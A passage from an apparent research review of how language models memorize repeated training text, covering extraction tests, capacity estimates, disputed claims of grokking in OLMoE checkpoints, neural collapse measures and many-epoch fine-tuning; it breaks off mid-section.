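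Li and colleagues found that the best number of repeats was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. The best number tended to be higher in domains with lower loss (correlation −0.94). But the study covers only four domains, so this pattern may not hold for others.

### Small pockets of many-epoch training

A large training run can therefore include many-epoch training on a small part of its data. In the worst case for Chudnovsky and colleagues' smallest model, more than 99.9% of the distinct text appeared once, while a pool of about 50,000 tokens appeared 1,400 times.

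Repetition in the pool is extreme by Chai and Xiong's variable $z$, which measures it relative to the unique text per parameter. If the pool were the whole dataset, $z$ would be about 950,000, compared with 2.4 million for Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition run. Unlike in a closed dataset, however, 90% of the training tokens come from outside the pool and keep changing the weights.

Hernandez et al. and Chudnovsky et al. measured how repeating a small part of the training text affects predictions on other text, in models of up to 800 million parameters. Other researchers have measured how repeating a domain affects held-out loss in that domain. These experiments repeated all the scarce text about equally often, but repetition in web text is probably much less even. A few passages may appear thousands of times while most appear once or twice.

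None of these studies tested for grokking, neural collapse or a second descent in held-out error within the repeated portion of the data. Average loss over the whole mix would hardly reveal these effects, because so little of the text is repeated. Researchers would need to track loss separately on the repeated passages and on unseen text of the same kind, and run a separate test of whether the model can recite the repeated passages word for word.

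## How many exposures memorization takes

Researchers usually measure verbatim memorization with an extraction test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set its standard form in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of a training passage and had it continue by picking the most likely token at each step. The passage counted as extractable only if all 50 generated tokens matched the original.

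They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, which had trained on an 825 GB text collection called the Pile. Few passages in the Pile have hundreds of copies, so a random sample would have missed them. Carlini and colleagues therefore built a sample with equal numbers of passages at each level of duplication, up to about 900 copies. Recall rose roughly with the logarithm of three quantities:

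- **Copies in the training data.** The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. With 100 copies and a 150-token prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6%.
- **Model size.** Each tenfold increase added about 19 percentage points.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

These rates are high because the sample is full of duplicates. On randomly chosen passages, the largest model completed about 7%, even with a 950-token prompt. GPT-2 XL, which had trained on different data, completed 2% of the same passages, so some were easy to predict. Models also complete more passages when given longer prompts, so a model may have memorized a passage even if it fails the test.

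In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a completion is evidence of memorization only if the model does better on its training text than on similar text it never saw. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so predictability could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

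The test can also give different results when repeated. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences they sampled from an existing list of memorized text. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers are the cause.

### Inserting passages a known number of times

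Text that is copied many times is often easy to predict, so natural duplicates make it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a model that fills in missing words, did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on some with more. Most passages in the 138-to-158 group were mainly blank space.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each passage appeared. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They first removed documents that matched the book passages, biographies and test questions they planned to insert, then inserted these 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

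One of their tests uses the loss to tell inserted passages from similar ones that they left out. Scores again run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies inserted | Passages from unpopular books | Invented biographies | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
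| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Exact recall takes more exposures than a measurable drop in loss. Wei and colleagues found that for Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the effect on loss was significant at 4 copies, but exact recall became significant only at 16.

There is no fixed threshold, however. With the same number of copies, the larger model memorized more, and models trained on the larger corpus memorized less. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also trained models on book excerpts repeated different numbers of times and found that, with ordinary next-token training, extraction rose with the logarithm of the number of repeats and then levelled off.

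Models can differ widely in how much repeated text they memorize. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results that appear to be grouped by number of copies. Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts for passages with one copy and 48.5% for passages with ten or more, although the second group had only 26 passages. For OLMo 3, the rate at ten or more copies was 2.8%. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also finds wide variation between model families, although memorization rises with model size within a family.

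### What happens to a passage seen once

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), an early study of forgetting, used a looser measure: the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. On a Wikipedia corpus of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer epochs to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly. The researchers then trained models once on a held-out batch and returned to the ordinary training data. Accuracy on that batch dropped quickly, then levelled off at a "forgetting baseline" that was higher for larger models. Training on the batch several times raised the baseline by only about a percentage point.

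Memory probably accounts for only part of the baseline. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so they would have a higher baseline even if they had forgotten the batch completely. Measuring how much of the batch a model still remembers requires a comparison with text it never trained on.

Wei and colleagues made that comparison and found that a single copy left the detection score close to chance. One copy of a test question still raised accuracy on three benchmarks. A single exposure can therefore improve accuracy slightly on average without making any one passage detectable.

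A model can forget even repeated passages if the exposures stop. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorization of them. Inserting them in the last quarter produced more memorization than spreading them through the run. This fits Bergsma and colleagues' finding that loss on early batches later rises almost to the loss on unseen text.

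Some rare passages do stay memorized. Eichin and colleagues compared sequences that the Pythia models had memorized from more than five copies in the training data with sequences memorized from five or fewer. Updates from other text tended to undo the memorization of the frequent sequences, so the model needed further exposures to restore it, but those updates had little effect on the rare sequences on average. However, the study covered only 32 sequences of each kind and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues also dispute Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorize faster, though they agree that larger models forget less.

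The number of exposures also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits. In 12-layer models, a sequence that appeared a tenth as often as another needed about a fifth as many exposures. This held until the model approached its capacity. Models memorize the rarer sequences later, when they have already had more training in memorization.

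To test this explanation, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, reached the 90% threshold for memorization on some of the new random-bit sequences after a single exposure. By the end, however, the models had forgotten the original set.

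### Hidden duplicates

Many passages that seem to appear only once in the training data closely resemble other passages in it. Wei and colleagues found this in a test set called ELLie. Models trained without any ELLie questions scored near zero, but models trained on some of the questions got more than half of the others right. Many questions shared a first sentence, which the duplicate check had missed.

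*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B had memorized, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained the model again. The new model could still complete a significant share of them. Software licences were common among the memorized documents, so near-copies and standard wording are a likely explanation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes earlier evidence that even heavily altered copies help a model memorize the original, an effect called mosaic memory.

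Deleting duplicates reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues compared a model trained on a web corpus with one trained on the same corpus with repeated 50-token strings removed. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the extraction rate fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. Passages with at least 408 copies remained much easier to extract, probably because the removal missed variants.

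Hidden duplicates make memorization seem to need fewer exposures than it does. *Position* (2026) argues that apparent memorization after one exposure is often reconstruction of templated text or frequent patterns, and that true verbatim memorization needs substantial repetition.

### Measuring memorization in bits

When a model reproduces a passage, an exact-match test can't show whether it memorized the passage or predicted it well. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) splits what a model knows about its training data into generalization, which is knowledge of the source that produced the data, and unintended memorization, which is knowledge of the particular examples. For instance, a model may correctly continue "What is 2 to the power of 100?" because it can do the calculation, even if the answer appeared in training.

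They measure information by compression. If a model gives a passage probability $p$, the passage can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A reference model represents general knowledge of the source, and the unintended memorization of a passage $x$ is the number of bits the trained model saves beyond it:

$$\max\left(0,\;\log_2\frac{p_{\mathrm{model}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right).$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. For real text, the reference is a larger model trained on much more data, including the same passages. It may have memorized some of them, which would make the estimate too low.

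Random data has no patterns to generalize from, so any information a model stores about it is memorized. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

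The models needed many exposures to each sequence to reach this limit. Training lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each batch, or about 2 billion exposures in total. A one-layer model with 469,000 parameters could store 1.7 million bits, or about 2,400 sequences. On a dataset of that size, it would have seen each sequence about 850,000 times. When Morris and colleagues trained a larger model on 4 and 8 million sequences, it was still below its capacity after about 500 and 250 exposures to each sequence, respectively. The limit of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore best read as applying to many-epoch training, and a model may store much less in a single pass.

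Other methods give lower figures. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when some sequences were much rarer than others, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts.

### When the data no longer fit

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated passages of web text. When the dataset was small enough to store, the models mostly memorized it. Once it exceeded their capacity, unintended memorization fell and held-out loss began to improve. The researchers suggest that a model unable to store every passage has to use patterns that many passages share. Held-out loss was worst when the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity, a form of double descent.

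Morris and colleagues call the start of generalization "grokking", but in their experiments it appears as models are trained on larger datasets, rather than after a delay in one model's training. The cause also differs. They argue that a model generalizes because it has run out of capacity to memorize, whereas the network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment had enough capacity to memorize its training set throughout.

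The change on web text came at roughly 100,000 passages. If these runs were as long as those on random data, the models had seen each passage about 20,000 times by the end. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens in a single pass.

The models trained on the largest text datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that all successful extraction from such a dataset is due to generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen text may contain near-copies of training passages, and that failure with one extraction method doesn't rule out success with another. They found a clear difference between seen and unseen text on Wikipedia. The two findings are compatible if the Wikipedia passages appeared more than once in the training data, since Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from theirs.

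### Room to store a training set

Nanda and colleagues' toy network trained on 3,830 sums, each with one of 113 possible answers. Storing an arbitrary answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so storing all the answers takes about 26,000 bits. By comparison, at the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens.

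| | Modular addition | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 227,000 | 8 billion |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | about 820,000 bits | about 29 billion bits |
| Items in the training set | 3,830 answers | 15 trillion tokens |
| Capacity per item | about 210 bits | about 0.002 bits |
| Bits needed per item | 6.8 | about 4 |

The last figure assumes 4 bytes per token and a loss of about 1 bit per byte, which is typical of Chai and Xiong's models. Both capacities are extrapolated from Morris and colleagues' estimates. The toy network has a different task and strong weight decay, and the language model is hundreds of times larger than any model they used. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, because even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the toy network could store its training answers four times over.

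The toy network can therefore memorize its whole training set before it learns the rule, which is why Song and Ye could use capacity to help predict grokking. A language model can't store its whole corpus at any plausible rate. If it used all its capacity to store text verbatim, it could hold about 7 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the corpus.

That is still enough space for tens of thousands of books, and the number of copies of a text helps determine whether the model memorizes it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a bestseller that probably has many copies and quotations online. Most of this text would be hard to extract, since the model would produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

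### Which kinds of memorization need repetition

A single exposure is enough to lower loss slightly, although the drop fades and is hard to detect. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models often learn facts and styles from documents they can't recite word for word. How many exposures a fact needs is a separate question, but those exposures don't have to be exact copies. When Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of the same biographies, the models could answer questions about the people in them.

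A model usually needs to see ordinary prose repeatedly before it can recite it. The likelihood of recitation rises with each doubling of the number of copies, then levels off. In the *Hubble* models, 16 copies were enough for measurable exact recall in some cases, but that number would change with the model, the corpus and the timing of the copies. A model can memorize an entire dataset of arbitrary answers only if the dataset is repeated many times and is small enough to fit in the model.

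The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Wei and colleagues' controlled insertion experiments only go up to 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the text used to train Llama 3 8B. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, but each copy has less effect in a larger corpus, so a current frontier model could need more or fewer copies than the models in these experiments.

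## Checkpoints of released language models

The developers of some open language models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Other researchers can use them to study how a large model changed over trillions of tokens without paying to train one. Several have looked for grokking and neural collapse, which are best known from models trained on small closed datasets.

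### A claim of grokking in a single pass

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, reported that grokking occurs in a language model that saw most of its training text about once. The model, OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), trained on 5 trillion tokens. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token, because a router in each layer sends the token to a few of that layer's subnetworks, called experts.

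Li and colleagues examined ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, using 10,000 samples of training text from each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They tracked each sample's average loss per token. They counted a sample as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value, and remained so at every later checkpoint.

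They measured generalization with benchmarks. The raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so each one first got three epochs of light fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. A test item counted as learned from the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, with at most one later error allowed. Li and colleagues then grouped the training samples and the test items by these dates and matched the groups by the similarity of their texts. They show four matched pairs from mathematics:

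| Training samples memorized at step | Share of training done by then | Test items correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 10% | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 20% | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 30% | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, accuracy on the test items jumped long after the loss on the training samples had levelled off. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because each group goes through it at a different time. They say that the usual form of grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its training set together and later generalizes to most test items together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

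Li and colleagues give several reasons for changing the definition. Language models are trained to predict the next token, but people judge them on tasks, some of which have no single correct text. Web data is so varied that the loss levels off at different times for different parts of the data. And because the model sees each sample about once, its loss on a sample can level off before it has trained on that sample. They acknowledge that this early low loss comes from combining things the model learned elsewhere, and that previous work might have called this generalization.

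These are good reasons to track benchmarks as well as loss. But a model can't have memorized a sample it hasn't seen, even if its loss on that sample is low, so the new definition no longer guarantees memorization, the first half of grokking. At step 5,000, OLMoE had processed only 0.4% of its training tokens, so it had probably not yet trained on the great majority of the samples counted as "memorized" by then. Even at step 370,000, about 70% of training remained.

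### How low the loss was

Another version of the paper, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, gives the thresholds in its appendices. Li and colleagues set a different threshold for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the samples would count as memorized before the final checkpoint. The number of memorized samples therefore depends on this target as well as on the model.

The loss thresholds tried in chemistry ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If the model sampled text from its own probabilities, its chance of reproducing a 50-token passage at that loss would be $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. These samples are easier than average for the model to predict, but most would fail any test of verbatim memorization.

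Benchmark accuracy can also rise sharply while loss hardly changes. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model's chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of solving the problem then rises from about 1% to 36%. If one token in ten of a similar training text depends on such a step, the average loss on that text falls by only 0.017, which is within the 0.05 that Li and colleagues allow for a loss that has levelled off. The same gradual improvement produces both the flat loss and the jump in accuracy, so the jump is not delayed in this example.

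### How the grouping shapes the curves

The method of grouping also produces much of the pattern. Each training group contains only samples whose loss stayed nearly constant after a given step, so its loss curve has to be flat after that step. Each test group contains only items that the model answered correctly from a given step on, so its accuracy curve has to jump at that step.

Random guessing can produce the same jump. If a model answered 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin at each of ten checkpoints, about 156 of the questions would have a wrong answer at the fifth checkpoint and right answers at all five after it. Accuracy on that group would be around 50% at the first four checkpoints, zero at the fifth, and 100% from then on. OLMoE did improve during training, so many of the real test items probably reflect learning, but a sharp jump in a group chosen for this pattern isn't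 evidence of a sudden change in the model.

The delays depend on the matching too. Li and colleagues focused on training samples memorized early, since these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards. For the group memorized at step 370,000, six of the other nine checkpoints come later, so even a randomly chosen test group would usually show a delay. For the group memorized at step 5,000, all nine come later. A fair test would shuffle the matches many times and check whether the real delays differ from the shuffled ones.

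### Changes in routing

Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model that could explain the delay. For each sample, they listed the experts that received most of the routing weight in each layer. They then compared pairs of samples by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Lists for samples from the same domain were similar at first, diverged, and became more similar again after the samples met the criterion for memorization. The final layer showed the opposite pattern, and comparisons between mathematics and code showed no steady trend.

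This measure correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, much more strongly than training or validation loss did. However, Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Their rank correlations for mathematics match what four checkpoints with one tie would give. Any two quantities that move steadily in one direction over four checkpoints will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

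Li and colleagues repeated the routing analysis on a 55-million-parameter model and tested it without fine-tuning. The correlations were again strong, so LoRA probably isn't responsible for them. But this experiment is also weakened by few checkpoints and shared trends. They also prove that simpler routing can improve generalization, but the proof assumes that the router doesn't change during training, so it can't explain the effect of a change in routing.

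Other work suggests that much of the routing settles early. Muennighoff and colleagues found that by step 5,000, up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices already matched those at the end of training. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports that in a similar model, agreement with the final choices rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and then steadily, passing 70% in most layers by the middle of training. These results are compatible with the slower changes that Li and colleagues measured, but they don't point to a distinct transition long after the loss levelled off.

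### A control that would decide

The missing comparison is with similar text that the model never trained on. Researchers could set aside random documents from each source before training and remove near-copies of them from the corpus. At every checkpoint, they would measure the gap between the loss on these held-out documents and the loss on documents the model had already seen. Grokking would require the gap to become large while the loss on seen documents is already low, and then shrink because the loss on held-out documents falls. If the gap stayed close to zero throughout, the model would just be getting better at predicting this kind of text. Existing evidence makes grokking unlikely for documents seen once, since Bergsma and colleagues found that loss on early batches ended up close to loss on unseen text.

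Researchers could also do the same with benchmarks by adding randomly chosen test questions and their answers to the training text, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*, and leaving out others of the same kind. If accuracy rose first on the included questions and much later on the rest, that would be delayed generalization on a single measure. Including some questions once and others 16 or 256 times would also show whether the delay depends on repetition.

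Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, came closer to this design. They criticize Li and colleagues for having no validation split and for using fine-tuning, which makes it unclear whether the changes come from pretraining. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on web text, then tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it. In one pair, Raymond is selling either "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either of its key phrases appeared word for word in the training text.

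The models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the others. This delay appeared for five kinds of grammar but not for a sixth. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays.

Exposure wasn't random, though. Phrases that appear in web text tend to contain common words, which are easier for a model early in training, and the random splits didn't account for this. The models were also far from fitting their training text, since training loss was still falling quickly, from 7.6 at step 100 to 4.0 at step 2,000. The result shows that models can handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but not that they generalize long after memorizing. Deleting a random half of the phrases from the corpus before training would separate the effect of exposure from that of common words.

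### Neural collapse as language models grow

A language model is a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore check its last-layer features for neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points are evenly spaced. Wu and Papyan (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024) checked 230 models that they trained themselves on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had between 3.4 and 205 million parameters and trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs.

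Text lacks the conditions that produce collapse in image classifiers. The stories use 29,233 different tokens, but the widest model represents each context with only 1,024 numbers, which allows at most 1,025 points to be equally far apart. Some tokens are also far more common than others. None of the models came close to predicting every token correctly, so none reached the terminal phase.

Even so, several measures moved towards collapse as the models grew and trained for longer. By Wu and Papyan's measure, features of the same class became less spread out relative to the distances between classes. Class means spread more evenly over a sphere, and the models more often predicted the class with the nearest mean. Other signs of collapse didn't appear. The angles between class means became less equal in larger models, and the output weights for a token didn't line up with its class mean.

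Most of these changes were associated with lower validation loss. To separate this association from the effect of model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model for a single epoch each, with the stories in different orders. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for about 49% of the variation in validation loss, and the spread within classes for about 19%. Small differences in geometry can therefore accompany better predictions even when no story is repeated. As the experiments on image classifiers showed, though, such a correlation doesn't mean that clustering improves generalization.

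The trend in the spread within classes may also be partly an artefact. The usual measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. Doubling the length of every feature vector leaves the usual measure unchanged but reduces theirs to a quarter. They also report that class means get longer in wider models and with more training, so some of the apparent collapse could come from this growth in length.

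Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found this problem in an earlier version of his work. A measure with the same extra division had shown collapse improving 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model in one family. The squared ratio of the two models' numbers of vector dimensions accounts for a factor of 64. With the usual measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

### Most of the variance lies within a token

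Abrahao avoids the problem of scale by measuring shares of the total variance. He ran 14 released models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and grouped their features by the token that came next. He then sorted the tokens into ten categories of similar tokens, which splits the variance exactly into three parts:

- Variation between the contexts of the same token accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance in 13 of the models.
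- Differences between tokens in the same category account for 4 to 13%.
- Differences between categories account for 4 to 12% in the same 13 models.

GPT-2 XL is the exception, with 69% within tokens and 28% between categories. Abrahao treats it as a special case because its category means lie almost on a line. The within-token share is large in every model and shows no consistent trend with size, whereas complete neural collapse would bring it to zero. Training larger models therefore doesn't seem to finish the collapse.

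### Why several possible next words prevent collapse

More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. A model computes the same features for this opening every time, so to predict well it has to give the comma a probability of about 75% in every story. It can't place the opening at the comma's point in feature space in some stories and at another token's point in the rest.

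Other contexts call for different probabilities, and this forces the features apart. Suppose two tokens, $a$ and $b$, are the only options, and the difference between their scores is $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the context's features and $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' output weights. To give $a$ a probability of $q$, the model needs

$$u \cdot h = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $a$ follows one context 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, the right values are 1.1 and −1.1. The two contexts must then be at least $2.2/|u|$ apart, even though $a$ sometimes follows both. If the model collapsed all the examples of $a$ to one point, it would make the same prediction in both contexts.

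Abrahao proved a general version for two tokens. Let $D$ be the variance of the features over all contexts followed by either token, $\bar q$ the average probability of $a$, and $R$ an upper limit on the length of $u$. Let $I$ be the amount of information, in nats, that the context gives the model about which token comes next. Then

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

If the two contexts above are equally common, $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.13, so the variance must be at least $0.52/R^2$. If $|u| = R$, the smallest variance that gives the right predictions is $1.21/R^2$. Larger output weights lower the minimum, so the result rules out complete collapse but doesn't determine how much variance remains. Abrahao has not proved this result for more than two tokens.

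The inequality held for all 286 pairs of tokens tested in four models. The variance in the score difference was typically 21 times the minimum. Tokens in the same category had more widely separated means when context was more important for choosing between them, but total variance within a category didn't follow this pattern. The evidence that variance reflects the information in the context is therefore stronger for the 4 to 13% of variance between tokens than for the much larger share within them.

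Heavy repetition could remove part of this obstacle, because a model that memorized its corpus could predict the next word with near certainty in most long contexts, though short contexts would still be ambiguous. Wu and Papyan stopped at ten epochs, and Abrahao studied ordinary pretraining runs, so neither study shows how far features would collapse after hundreds of passes.

### Why the average cosine proves nothing

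Some studies test whether class means are evenly spaced by checking whether the average cosine over all pairs is close to $-1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. But the average is $-1/(K-1)$ for any vectors that have the same length and are measured from their own mean, even if the angles between them differ. This follows from the same calculation that gave 120 degrees for three classes.

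Four vectors can have the same average pairwise cosine as the evenly spaced corners of a regular tetrahedron, −1/3, without being evenly spaced. If two point left and two point right along a single line, two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of −1, which also averages −1/3. In Abrahao's earlier version, ten categories had an average cosine of about −0.10, close to the ideal −0.111, and he took this as a sign of collapse. He later found that random groupings did as well or better.

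The individual cosines do provide evidence. They are all −1/3 in the tetrahedron, while on the line they differ from −1/3 by 0.89 on average. Papyan and colleagues measured these pair-by-pair differences in their image classifiers, so this objection doesn't apply to their result.

### Category structure that comes and goes

Abrahao also followed the variance shares through training. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, the share of variance between categories stayed near 3% for the first 16 steps and then rose severalfold between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21% by step 512 and fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. It recovered only slightly in one other size. In the 1-billion-parameter model it didn't recover at all, and Abrahao doesn't know why.

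He then set four criteria in advance and tested them on a different model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, which trained for one epoch:

| Training tokens | Share of variance between categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Three of the four criteria passed, including the early peak and the later partial recovery. The fourth failed. A standard measure of collapse worsened after its early best value, as predicted, but by a factor of 1.21 instead of the required 1.3.

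The peak came after about 1 billion tokens, or 0.025% of the run, when the model had repeated hardly any text. Coarse grouping of tokens therefore doesn't need many epochs. It also appeared long before the model could have fitted its training data, whereas neural collapse in image classifiers continues well after they have fitted theirs. Abrahao explains the partial recovery by arguing that the model still needs categories to predict which kind of word comes next. This is consistent with the measurements but doesn't predict when the recovery should begin or how large it should be.

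### Phases shared by different architectures

Other changes in pretraining follow a regular order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The study measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to words in ordinary sentences that were not in its training data.

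They then predicted these probabilities from three simple quantities:

$$\log p_{\mathrm{model}} \approx \beta_1\log p_1 + \beta_5\log p_5 + \beta_s s.$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's overall frequency, $p_5$ is how often it follows the previous four words in a large corpus, and $s$ is how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. All the quantities are rescaled so the coefficients can be compared.

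Every model went through the same three phases. At first, its predictions came to match word frequency, and the three quantities together explained 86 to 98% of the variation. Next, the weight on frequency fell while the weight on five-word sequences rose. Finally, the changes slowed. The three quantities still explained at least half of the variation in this phase, with the lowest figures in the largest models.

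Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves, using the same text in the same order for all three architectures. These runs lasted 4,000 steps and covered about 2 billion tokens, only part of the corpus, so the phases occur without repeated passes. Performance on unseen examples changes in stages even though the models don't first fit a fixed training set, as with the sudden drops in loss on fresh arithmetic data. In the paper, "overfitting" to word sequences means that the models' predictions resemble simple word counts, not that held-out loss rises.

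In a single pass, a model may see a document once but a common pair of words thousands of times, so it still learns word sequences through repetition. This may also explain part of the delay that Muckatira and colleagues found. A model in its second phase would do better on "this sketch" if it had seen those two words together, and better on common words in general.

### What saved checkpoints can't show

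By a later checkpoint in a released training run, the model has trained on more text, the learning rate is usually different, and the data mix may have changed. A researcher who sees routing, feature geometry and accuracy change over the same period can't tell whether one change caused another or whether they share a cause. Abrahao states that he ran no intervention.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits what researchers can find. Li and colleagues' checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so they would miss any delay much shorter than that. OLMo 2 has no public checkpoint between the start of training and step 300, and the jump in category structure that Abrahao saw in Pythia came before step 300. Researchers also need to check the files, because in Abrahao's earlier work eight supposed checkpoints of one Pythia model all contained the final weights, which made the model's development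 look flat.

Researchers can still run experiments by resuming training from public checkpoints under different conditions. To test Li and colleagues' explanation, they could freeze the router after the loss on a group of samples has levelled off and continue training the rest of the model. If benchmark accuracy rose just as much, the later changes in routing wouldn't be necessary for the improvement. To test the role of repetition, they could continue training two copies of the same checkpoint for the same number of steps, one on new text and the other on a small part of the old text, and track the performance of both on documents that neither has seen.

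## Fine-tuning on small datasets for many epochs

Pretraining rarely repeats a whole corpus more than a few times. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on much smaller datasets, often for many epochs. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) describes two well-known recipes for teaching a model to reason, s1 and LIMO. Each uses at most a thousand worked solutions, and s1 trains for 5 epochs while LIMO trains for 15.

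A large model can easily memorize datasets of this size. Four hundred solutions of up to 10,000 tokens each contain at most 4 million tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters could store them more than a thousand times over if it holds 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues estimate.

### Repeating a few hundred solutions

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to repeat a small dataset or train once on a large one. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on long step-by-step answers written by other models. Each update used one example, so with 51,200 updates a model could train once on 51,200 examples or 128 times on 400.

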